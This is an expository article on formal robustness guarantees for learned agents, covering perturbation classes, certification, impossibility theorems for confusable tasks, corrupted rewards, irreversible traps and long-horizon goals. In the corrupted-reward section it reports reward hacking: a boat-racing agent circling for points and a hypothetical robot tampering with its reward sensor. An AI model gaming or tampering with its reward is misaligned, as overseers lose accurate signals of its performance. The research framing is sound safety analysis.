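# Formal robustness guarantees for learned agents: what is impossible in general and what can be certified for restricted perturbations

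## What a robustness guarantee for a learned agent states

A robustness guarantee is a proved statement that an agent trained by machine learning will keep performing acceptably under every change in a stated set. The agent might be a program that steers a car, balances a robot or answers customers' emails. Unlike test results, the guarantee also covers changes in the set that nobody tried. Work on these guarantees comes from reinforcement learning, control theory and software verification, and researchers in the three fields use "robust" to mean rather different things.

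### Agents, tasks and perturbations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The rule by which the state responds to actions is the environment's dynamics. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

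E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A task is an environment together with a measure of success in it. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes it as a pair (E, U), where E now stands for the environment and U scores a complete history of what happened. Driving to the airport quickly and driving there smoothly are two tasks in one environment. A task family is the set of tasks that a claim covers, for example all trips within one city. Many current agents learn which task they face only when a user asks for it, so Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give the policy a task description as an extra input, alongside observations and past actions.

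A perturbation is a change to any part of this arrangement. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings and hits a wall because a reading was wrong. Here the perturbation affects the car's observations, but the same example can illustrate perturbations to the other parts.

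| What changes | Example | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | GPS places the car three metres too far left | The car's true position |
| Actions | The policy asks for ten degrees of steering and the worn linkage delivers eight | What the sensors report |
| Rewards | A faulty meter credits the car with fuel it did not save | The drive itself |
| Training data | Some recorded drives run red lights, under the label "good driving" | The roads the car will meet later |
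| Dynamics | Ice doubles the braking distance | What the sensors report, and the destination |
| Task | The passenger wants the smoothest route instead of the fastest | The roads and the car |

Corrupted training data and corrupted rewards during training change which policy training produces. A guarantee against them must therefore apply to the learning procedure. It states that for every data set that differs from the given one in at most k examples, training produces a policy that performs well enough. The other entries in the table concern a finished policy.

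A guarantee covers a set of perturbations called its perturbation class, or threat model in security papers. Zhang and colleagues define one by giving each true state s a set B(s) of states that the agent may observe instead, typically states close to s, such as positions within the sensor's error. They need this restriction because the problem becomes trivial if an adversary can replace any observation with any other.

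The size limit can apply at each step (a radius) or to a whole episode (a budget). Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a budget B on the square root of the summed squares of all the perturbations in an episode. With B = 1, an adversary can apply a perturbation of size 0.1 at each of a hundred steps, or one of size 1 at a single step. In the video game Pong, it would concentrate the perturbations on the moments when the ball nears the paddle. Small errors also accumulate, because one wrong action changes everything the agent observes afterwards. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding as the difference from ordinary supervised learning, and adds that, as a result, an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from.

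### The guarantee as a quantified statement

Let J(π, τ) be the performance of policy π on task τ, and let Δ(τ) be the task after perturbation Δ. A robustness guarantee for π over a task family T and a perturbation class D then reads:

for every τ in T and every Δ in D, J(π, Δ(τ)) ≥ c.

Kumar and colleagues prove a statement of exactly this form for one task at a time. In their version, J is the expected total reward, D contains every sequence of observation errors within the budget B, and c is a lower bound on J for every sequence in D. Other papers change one part of the statement or another, and the changes are easy to miss.

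The phrase "every τ in T" makes the guarantee a worst-case one. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.95 on 99 tasks and with probability 0.1 on the hundredth. Its worst case is 0.1. If all hundred tasks are equally likely, its average is about 0.94, and with probability 0.99 over the draw of a task it reaches 0.95. Majumdar prefers the average and high-probability forms because worst-case claims are unstable. Adding one badly chosen task to T can lower the worst case to the agent's score on that task. That is correct, and it is a fair complaint when grading general competence. For safety, however, the sensitivity to a single task is a reason to use the worst case, because the hundredth task may be the one that involves a pedestrian. The average and high-probability forms also require a probability distribution over tasks, and the guarantee no longer applies if the real mix of tasks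 differs from the assumed one.

The inequality "J ≥ c" also has variants. A fixed threshold is simple but ignores how hard the task is. Regret, the best achievable performance minus the agent's own, accounts for this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio version: for every goal with at most n successive sub-goals, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or else find an engineer. If the best possible robot succeeds half the time, δ = 0.1 requires a success rate of 45 per cent, whereas no robot could meet a fixed threshold of 80 per cent. However, an agent can have low regret and still do harm. If a flood closes all the roads, no car can reach the airport, so a car that drives straight into the water has zero regret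 unless the measure of success also counts the damage.

A third option allows performance under perturbation to fall at most ε below nominal performance, which is the agent's performance without perturbation. Majumdar defines robustness this way, for at least a fixed share of tasks. A policy can meet this condition and still perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state toy environment in which the best policy for normal conditions earns nothing once an adversary swaps its observations, while a policy that acts at random earns the same as before. The random policy is perfectly robust in the relative sense, though it performs worse than the best policy under normal conditions. A bound on relative loss therefore needs a bound on nominal performance as well.

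Even the full worst-case value is not enough to decide which agent to prefer. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which every policy achieves the optimal worst-case value, but only one is also best under the most favourable dynamics in the class.

### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

"There is one policy π that is robust on every task τ" is a stronger claim than "for each task τ there is a robust policy π." Always keeping left is safe in Britain and always keeping right is safe in France, but neither policy is safe in both countries. In symbols, ∃π ∀τ implies ∀τ ∃π, but the converse does not hold.

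*One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) makes the weaker claim. Its method learns a collection of policies, and its propositions show that for each environment in a certain set around the training environment, the matching collection contains an optimal policy. Whoever deploys the collection still has to find out which policy fits their environment, and a wrong guess may have serious consequences.

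The gap closes when the agent knows its task. If the agent receives a task description as input, as in the set-up of Slutzky and colleagues, a single policy can read the description and act as the separate policy for that task would. For example, a car that reads road signs can keep left in Dover and right in Calais. This fails when the observations and the description don't distinguish two tasks until it is too late. The regret bound in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies to a family of policies π_σ, one for each shift σ in the environment, which corresponds to an idealised agent that knows what shift has occurred. "Robust" in that title therefore does not mean that one fixed policy handles unannounced shifts.

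The same mistake is harder to spot when a guarantee allows some failures. If we set the permitted failure share at 5 per cent, Majumdar's condition has the form "for every perturbation, at least 95 per cent of tasks keep their performance". Suppose there are a hundred equally likely tasks and twenty perturbations, each of which ruins performance on a different five tasks. The condition holds because each perturbation leaves the other 95 tasks unaffected. But no task withstands all twenty perturbations, so an adversary who sees the task before choosing the perturbation can always ruin the agent's performance.

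Zhang and colleagues prove that when an adversary perturbs observations in the worst possible way, sometimes no policy that acts on the current observation alone is best from every starting state, because improving performance from one state lowers it from another. A threshold guarantee requires only a policy whose performance stays above c from every starting state, and such a policy can exist even when no single best policy does.

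### Scores under attack, robust training and proved bounds

Researchers call agents "robust" on the basis of three different kinds of evidence. Often the word means that an agent scored well against known attacks, which is empirical robustness. Such a score is an upper bound on the agent's true worst-case performance, because a cleverer attack might lower it further. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022), a survey, reports that many defences that looked successful later weakened against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

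In other work, the word describes how the agent was trained. Adversarial training exposes the agent to perturbations while it learns, and Schott and colleagues present it as a way to improve robustness to unknown changes. It may do so, but the method doesn't itself provide a bound, and the agent may still perform poorly under attack. In Pong results that Zhang and colleagues cite from earlier work, adversarial training raised an agent's score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, when the highest possible is +21.

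The remaining sense is certified robustness, which is a proof that performance cannot fall below some level for any perturbation in the class. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of certified methods for neural networks, describes attacks as bounding worst-case performance from above and proofs as bounding it from below. If the best known attack holds an agent to 12 points and a proof shows that it always gets at least 7, its true worst case lies between 7 and 12. The review also explains that some training methods aim to raise the level that can be proved, but a proof is still needed after training.

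Kumar and colleagues proved lower bounds on the average reward of agents that add random noise to their own observations. In Pong and the pole-balancing task Cartpole, these bounds were higher than the scores of undefended agents under a practical attack, which is good evidence that the bounds are informative. The noisy agents scored far above their bounds under attack, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak.

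### Certificates, soundness and completeness

A certificate is the output of a procedure that proves a guarantee for one particular trained agent. The procedure takes the agent and a perturbation class and returns "certified" or "not verified". It is sound if it never certifies a false guarantee, and complete if it certifies every true one. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a procedure that refuses every agent is sound and one that approves every agent is complete.

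Practical procedures are sound but usually incomplete, since exact answers require a great deal of computation for large networks. Suppose a driving policy brakes whenever its score for "brake" exceeds its score for "continue", and the smallest lead "brake" can have over all permitted sensor errors is 0.3, so the policy always brakes. A procedure that propagates bounds through the network computes only a lower bound on that lead. It might get −0.1 and return "not verified". Li and colleagues stress that this result is ambiguous, because the agent may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose. They also distinguish deterministic procedures from probabilistic ones, which are allowed a small chance, say 0.1 per cent, of certifying an agent that is not robust.

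### Two readings of "universal"

A guarantee is universal if it leaves the task family T or the perturbation class D unrestricted. "Robust on all tasks" and "robust to all perturbations" are separate claims, and a theorem that rules out one does not necessarily rule out the other. But if a perturbation can turn any task into any other, a guarantee for a single task under all perturbations is also a guarantee for every task.

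Majumdar's theorem, under the heading "Impossibility of Universal Robustness", states that a guarantee fails if some perturbation in D lowers performance by more than the permitted ε on a set of tasks with positive probability, whatever share of failures the guarantee permits. The proof works only if that share is zero. If the guarantee permits failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the perturbation lowers performance by more than ε on only 1 per cent, the guarantee still holds. With the share at zero, the theorem is true but nearly restates the definition. Majumdar is still right to draw the corollary that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies the perturbations and the distribution of tasks.

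*Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) defines a policy's robust value as its worst expected reward over a set of environments. It observes that if some of those environments never appear in training, finding the policy with the highest robust value is impossible without further assumptions. If the observed variables account for every way the environments shift the rewards, however, learning from all the training data pooled together is optimal.

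Two questions remain. Which features of a task family or perturbation class make a universal guarantee impossible for any agent, however it is trained? And which restrictions on tasks or perturbations make a guarantee provable, how much computation and loss of performance does that guarantee require, and how much of what the agent could encounter does it leave uncovered?

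## Tasks that cannot be told apart

A universal guarantee fails if the task family contains two tasks that look the same to the agent but need opposite actions. Several impossibility theorems for learned agents are versions of this short argument, and they differ mainly in why the agent cannot tell the tasks apart.

### A sign and two doors

A robot walks down a corridor to two doors and must pick the one that leads to its goal. A sign reads +1 if the goal is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. An adversary can change the robot's reading of the sign by at most r.

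If r is below 1, the robot can always succeed by going left when the reading is positive and right otherwise, because the reading is at least 1 − r when the goal is on the left and at most −(1 − r) when it is on the right. At r = 1, the adversary can subtract 1 from the +1 or add 1 to the −1, so the robot may read 0 in both tasks. If it goes left with probability p at that reading, it succeeds with probability p when the goal is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right. The smaller of these probabilities is at most ½, which the robot can achieve by tossing a coin. If it instead makes the same choice every time it reads 0, it always fails in one of the tasks at that reading. The best possible guarantee therefore drops from 1 to ½ at r = 1. A larger network or more training data can't change that, because the bound holds for every p.

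The critical radius is half the distance between the two true readings, so signs of +3 and −3 would tolerate any error below 3. Taking several readings helps only if the adversary cannot spoil all of them. With a limit of 1 on each reading, it can set every one to 0, so extra readings do not help. Under a budget for the whole episode, like the one Kumar and colleagues use, the n readings in one task are 2√n away from those in the other, and the adversary needs a budget of at least √n to make them identical. A budget of 3 can therefore hide the difference in nine readings but not in ten.

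The argument rests on four premises, and a guarantee can survive if any of them is false.

| Premise | In the corridor | A case where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks belong to the family | The goal may be behind either door | In this building the goal is always on the left |
| A permitted perturbation makes everything the agent observes the same | Both readings can become 0 | The robot also has a camera that the adversary cannot touch |
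| No action is good enough in both tasks | Each door is right in one task only | The robot can wait for a guard and still earn 0.7 in either task |
| One policy has to serve both tasks | The same robot walks both corridors | An engineer who knows the building installs the matching policy |

A weaker limit holds when the two tasks produce similar but not identical observations. Let d be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tasks give to any event the robot could observe before it chooses. The robot's success probabilities on the two tasks then add up to at most 1 + d, so it can guarantee a success probability of at most (1 + d)/2 on both. If d is 0.2, no policy can guarantee more than 0.6.

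### Rewards that may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, apply this reasoning to agents that learn from rewards. In their model, every state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only C(s, r(s)), where the corruption function C may distort the reward differently in each state. Regret is calculated from the true reward alone. In one of their examples, a real agent in a boat-racing game collected high rewards by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. In a hypothetical example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

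"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem: if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret a policy could have.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − r(s), and the corruption function first flips this value back and then applies C. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. If M and m are the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original world, the best total in the mirror world is t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m,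 so at least one of them is no less than (M − m)/2. Choosing the world with the largest M − m completes the proof.

Suppose the house robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower, which reads 1, and baking cakes, which reads 0. A robot that spends 70 steps in the shower has a regret of 30 if the readings are true and 70 if the mirror world is the real one. Every division leaves a regret of at least 50 in one of the two worlds.

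The same algebra applies without any corruption if the family contains both a reward function R and its negative −R, and the agent never learns which one applies. A policy that earns G under R earns −G under −R, so its regrets are again M − G and G − m. A heating system has this problem if it doesn't know whether its owner wants the house warmer or colder, however well it can control the temperature.

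### One pair is enough

Everitt and colleagues call their theorem "not surprising", because the observed reward has no connection to the true one if any corruption is possible. An easy objection is that no real task family contains a mirror image of every task. For example, the designers of a house robot can safely exclude a world in which flooded kitchens are good and clean floors are bad.

That is a fair objection to the theorem's premise, but the guarantee still fails, because the proof needs only a family containing one world and its mirror image. To restore the guarantee, a designer has to find every confusable pair and either exclude one member or show that the pair doesn't matter. The regret that a mirror pair forces is half its own M − m, so a pair matters little when its best and worst choices earn nearly the same. If the worst choice earns 99 and the best earns 100, the unavoidable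 regret is half a point. If a guarantee concerns average performance, a rare pair also has little effect, as long as the mix of tasks stays as the designers assumed.

Another theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that even a mild family can contain a damaging pair. They assume that some states are known to be free of corruption and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any state, and high rewards are common. At least half the risky states have a true reward of ½ or more, at least nine tenths have 0.1 or more, and so on.

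Everitt and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which at most two states are corrupt. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards purely as evidence and maximises expected true reward. Both have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With a hundred risky states, each agent loses 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

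The result for the Bayesian agent is more instructive because this agent isn't trying to inflate its observed rewards. After visiting every state, it settles in the one it believes is best. Another world could have the same observed rewards, but with the lowest true reward in this state and a true reward of 1 in the state with the lowest observed reward. Only two observed rewards are false in that world, so it satisfies all the restrictions. The agent can't distinguish it from the original world, so it stays in the state with the lowest true reward.

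The theorem covers only these two agents, however. They commit to a single state, like the robot that always goes left at a reading of 0, so their regret comes close to 1. This is well above 1/2, the lower bound that the mirror argument gives for every agent.

### Better evidence and less commitment

An obvious restriction is to assume that every observed reward lies within ε of the true one. An agent that maximises observed reward then loses at most 2ε per step, since it can overrate its own choice by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because it is false in all their examples. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0.

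They make more progress by changing what the agent can observe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward reading. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can learn about one state while it is in another, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent is told in both states that state 1 has reward 0 and state 2 has reward 1, the report must be true, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent that reads 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 can exclude only one of the four possible reward combinations, the one in which both readings are false.

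If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. Its average regret per step then goes to zero. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. If up to three states may be corrupt, for example, observations from seven states are enough, because at least four will be correct. Everitt and colleagues expect stories about human values, and careful evaluations by a supervisor in the laboratory, to meet this condition in realistic settings. An agent that infers values by watching a person act may not meet it, because it observes the person only from its current state.

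Their proof gives an upper bound on the expected learning time, which is about 21 billion steps for ten states, four actions and at most five expected steps between any two states. The actual time may be far shorter, since the proof relies on an agent that wanders at random. A more serious limit is the assumption that errors depend on where the agent is when it asks. A supervisor who wrongly approves of long showers will give the same answer in every room, so the vote will be unanimous but wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their no-free-lunch theorem applies again if all states can be corrupt in a consistent way.

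*Quantilisation* needs no extra evidence. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. With the best choice of δ, its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

where N is the number of states. Suppose there are 2,000 states and two are corrupt. The best δ is about 0.97, and because high rewards are common in this family, at least 63 states reach it. The agent picks a corrupt one with a probability of about 3 per cent at most, and otherwise earns at least 0.97 per step. Its regret is about 0.06, against nearly 1 for the agents that commit to a favourite. The bound weakens quickly as corruption spreads, to 0.19 if 1 per cent of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10 per cent are.

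The random choice has to be among states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment where only one action leads to the good state and many lead to the corrupt one. An agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilising agent is in that state half the time. They also extend the method to environments where the agent can't remain in one state, but describe that version as unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it needs.

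### Steps that cannot be undone

In the corridor, an adversary hid the difference between the tasks. In a second version there is no sign and no adversary, and the robot can find out what is behind a door only by going through it. One room contains the goal, and the other contains a shaft that the robot can't climb out of. The two tasks look identical until the robot goes through a door, so the two-task argument applies to the task family itself, without any perturbation. If the robot gets a reward of 1 per step at the goal and 0 in the shaft, the worst-case expected regret over 1,000 steps is at least 500, and it grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the shaft is replaced with an empty room that takes ten steps to leave, the robot loses about ten points whether the task lasts a thousand steps or a million.

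How much reward an agent loses from a mistake depends on how long it takes to recover. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a known lower bound on worst-case regret for environments whose next state depends only on the current state and action. The bound grows like √(D·S·A·T), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps and D the diameter, meaning the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect. Quadrupling D doubles the bound, and a trap makes D infinite because the agent cannot get back out.

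Some theorists have responded with a weaker standard. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. The strong version requires the shortfall itself to go to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does.

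No policy meets the strong version. The proof uses two environments. In the first, the action "up" earns ½ and "down" earns 0, so a policy that meets the standard must at some point stop making long runs of "down". The second environment is the same, except that a long unbroken run of "down" after that point unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes such a run, so it never discovers the difference, and it earns at most ½ per step when a value of at least ¾ was available. No computable policy meets the weak version either, because one can build an environment that simulates the policy and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy is about to take.

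Both constructions depend on knowing exactly what the policy will do. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a deterministic function of the history, so their theorem covers only deterministic agents, although they write in their abstract that "no agent" can satisfy the strong version. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, construct a randomised agent that satisfies it. Its probability of exploring falls to zero, but it never stops exploring, much as an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t still explores infinitely often. Their proof covers all computable environments, including stochastic ones, provided that the agent does not become more and more far-sighted.

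Meeting the standard may not be desirable, though. Lattimore and Hutter themselves point out that an agent that enters a "hell" with no exit, such as the robot at the bottom of the shaft, counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) goes further and argues that the standard leads agents into such places. Its main theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Then, for any event, including the agent's own destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it.

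The proof again compares two environments. Suppose the agent tries some risky manoeuvre only nine times. Some computable environment matches the true one until the tenth attempt and gives maximal reward forever after it. The agent has seen nothing to rule this environment out, and the standard requires near-optimal behaviour there too, so the agent has to try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt is fatal with a probability of at least 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and it falls further with each additional attempt.

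The title is a little more dramatic than the theorem. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, so an agent behind a permanent fence at the cliff edge would count. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, but defend it for capable agents in the real world, which couldn't lose every way of destroying themselves without also losing many useful abilities.

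The premise about the task family matters more. The agent keeps jumping because it must do well even in a world where the tenth jump leads to paradise. An agent that considers such a world very improbable can decline to jump. In an example from the same 2020 paper, a safe action always earns ½, while a risky one earns either 0 for ever or 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. A Bayesian agent starts by giving these two possibilities equal probability, which makes the risky action worth trying. If a try at step 100 still earns nothing, the probability that the risky action earns 0 for ever rises to 102/103, and the agent does better to stop trying it. It may then miss rewards that become available at step 5,000. The agent has given up the guarantee for that world to reduce its risk in the others.

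A guarantee measured from the start becomes possible again if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues study Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. If the environment is also recoverable, and the discounting meets some minor conditions, total regret is sublinear, so regret per step goes to zero. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents recoverability as the link between the two results. A low shortfall from the present position implies low regret overall only if no earlier mistake has ruined that position. The theorem gives no rate, so it would allow a million bad steps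 at the start, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

When traps do exist, a mentor can supply the missing information. Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor whenever it would otherwise explore. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero. The mentor must be safe but can be far from optimal. The agent may never discover an opportunity that the mentor avoids, so it has no guarantee of matching the best possible policy.

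An agent could also wait to learn its objective. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) formalises a game in which an agent starts without knowing its objective and a person tells it later. The possible objectives may call for opposite actions, and the agent's unavoidable loss comes from whatever it has made irreversible before it is told. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue various other goals. The method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds even when those goals were randomly generated, and Turner also applied it in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. These experimental results do not bound the harm an agent could do.

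### No-free-lunch theorems for search and learning

The name "no free lunch" comes from theorems about optimisation that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, to which Everitt and colleagues compare their own. The 1997 theorems concern methods that search for the highest value of an unknown function on a finite set of points. If every function is equally likely, the values seen so far give no information about the remaining points, and all methods that avoid repeating a point do equally well on average. This is again because tasks can be confused, since for every function with a high value at the method's next point, another has the same values at all earlier points but a low value at that one. The result is an average under one particular distribution and need not hold if some functions are more likely than others, whereas a single confusable pair rules out a worst-case guarantee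 under any distribution.

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version for learning policies. The learner has to find a policy whose performance is within ε of the best in a given collection Π. There are A actions, X states and H steps in an episode. For some collections, any learning method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

min{ Aᴴ, |Π|, X·A } / ε²

where |Π| is the number of policies. A combination lock illustrates the reason. Suppose every six-digit code opens the lock half the time, except for one code that opens it slightly more often. Two locks with different special codes look the same until the learner has tried one of those codes often enough to notice, which takes about 1/ε² attempts. With a million codes, it has little choice but to go through them.

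A learner can tell the tasks in this theorem apart with enough samples, so the obstacle is different from the sign that reads 0. The bound holds even if the learner can undo any mistake by restarting a simulator from any state. It limits the search for a good policy but does not rule out that one exists. Someone who knows the code can write it into the policy without any samples.

Li also shows that the bound is nearly tight. With 200 candidate policies and ε = 0.1, the learner can run each policy about a hundred times and keep the best. This takes about 20,000 episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. Learning is feasible if any one of the three quantities is small. If there are too many states and too many policies to go through, Aᴴ must be small, but with four actions and twenty steps it exceeds a trillion.

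## Long tasks and the world knowledge a guarantee requires

A guarantee can fail even when the agent can tell its tasks apart and undo its mistakes. If a task has many steps, an agent that performs each one slightly worse than the best possible agent can do much worse on the whole task. A guarantee over long tasks also requires accurate knowledge of the environment, and several theorems give the accuracy required.

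### Small losses over many sub-goals

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent can have a universal guarantee over goals of unlimited length. The goals they consider are made of sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in sequence, so "fetch the key, open the door, return to the start" has depth 3. A goal can also include alternatives, as the maintenance robot's did. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible mistakes. The failure rate δ is the largest permitted relative shortfall from the best achievable success, as in Richens and colleagues' guarantee.

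Their Proposition 3.1 concerns deterministic policies without memory, which choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. If such a policy is not optimal, then for every δ below 1 there is a goal on which it breaks the guarantee.

The proof starts from a goal on which the policy falls short of the best achievable success by some fraction γ. It then constructs a longer goal that repeats the original one N times, returning to the starting state in between. The policy's success relative to the best agent's is at most (1 − γ)ᴺ, which falls below 1 − δ once N is large enough. With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, 69 repetitions are enough.

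This proof has a gap because it multiplies the success probabilities as if the policy behaved the same way under the long goal as under the short one. The goal is an input to the policy, so its behavior may differ between the two. For example, a robot could occasionally fail when asked for one cup of tea but make every cup correctly when asked for a hundred.

The proposition is still true, for a simpler reason unrelated to compounding. Suppose a hall has a green button and a red button that leave no trace when pressed, and the goal is to press green and then red. A deterministic policy without memory always does the same thing in the hall, so it never presses both. It always fails this depth-2 goal, which an agent with memory always achieves.

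The result therefore shows that such goals require memory but leaves open what an agent with memory can achieve. Richens and colleagues let their agents use the whole history because sequences of sub-goals generally require it. Suppose an agent with memory is optimal on every goal except one, where it falls short by 1 per cent. This agent is not optimal, yet its failure rate is 1 per cent at every depth. Lu and colleagues' conclusion that universal bounds cannot be achieved needs a different argument.

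Losses do compound for an agent that loses the same fraction at every sub-goal. The table gives its success as a share of the best achievable.

| Loss per sub-goal | 10 sub-goals | 100 sub-goals | 1,000 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Any positive loss per sub-goal is too large at some depth, but a guarantee is still possible at a fixed depth. For example, an agent that may lose 10 per cent in total over 100 sub-goals has to keep its loss to about 0.1 per cent on each.

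Compounding also requires each failure to be final. A robot that drops the key and picks it up again loses time, but the delay does not matter if the goal is only to open the door eventually.

The failure rate is also a ratio, which can make a small difference look large. Suppose the best agent completes each sub-goal with probability 0.9 and another agent with probability 0.891, a relative loss of 1 per cent. After 100 sub-goals, the weaker agent's probability of success is 37 per cent of the best agent's, but the best agent succeeds only about three times in 100,000. If regret is instead the difference between the two probabilities, it is at most 0.034 at any depth.

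### What an agent must know to reach deep goals

Conversely, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has a guarantee over all goals up to some depth, its policy contains an approximate model of the environment. This model is an estimate of every transition probability, the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume an environment like the one above, with at least two actions, an agent that observes the full state, and a deterministic policy.

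The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices in a series of bets. For example, a robot might face a sticky drawer that opens with probability 0.3 on each pull. It can meet its goal either by raising its left arm and then opening the drawer at most k times in ten pulls, or by raising its right arm and then opening it more than k times. Its first action commits it to one alternative and so shows which one its policy favours.

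For k = 2, the alternatives have probabilities 0.38 and 0.62, so an optimal robot raises its right arm. For k = 3, they have probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, so it raises its left arm. Someone who sees the choice switch at 3 can infer that the drawer opens in roughly three pulls out of ten. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes.

An imperfect agent may switch somewhere else, but its failure rate limits how far away. The wrong choice at k = 2 would give the robot 62 per cent of the best achievable success. A guarantee with δ = 0.1 excludes that choice, while one with δ = 0.4 allows it. Working this out for all cases, Richens and colleagues show that the estimate p̂ satisfies

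|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the depth of the goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the main bound falls to 0.05 at a depth of 203. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success must know the probability to within 0.05 if its guarantee extends to a depth of 2,001.

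This theorem is a better argument against universal guarantees than the proof by repetition. For any δ below 1, the permitted error goes to zero as the depth grows, so an agent with the same failure rate at every depth would have to know every transition probability exactly. An agent that learned from finite data generally cannot know them exactly.

Suppose an agent does not know whether a transition has probability 0.50 or 0.51. To meet its goal, it must bet correctly on whether 10,000 attempts will produce at most 5,050 successes or more than 5,050. The right bet succeeds with a probability of about 0.84 in either environment, and the wrong one with about 0.16. A deterministic agent that makes the same bet in both environments has a failure rate of about 0.81 in one of them. Memory doesn't help, because the agent has to bet before its first new attempt. To tell the two environments apart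 with 84 per cent reliability, it would have needed about 10,000 observations of that transition during training.

This argument doesn't apply to environments where the outcome of every action is certain. An agent that knows the exact rules of such an environment and has enough computing power to plan can be optimal at any depth.

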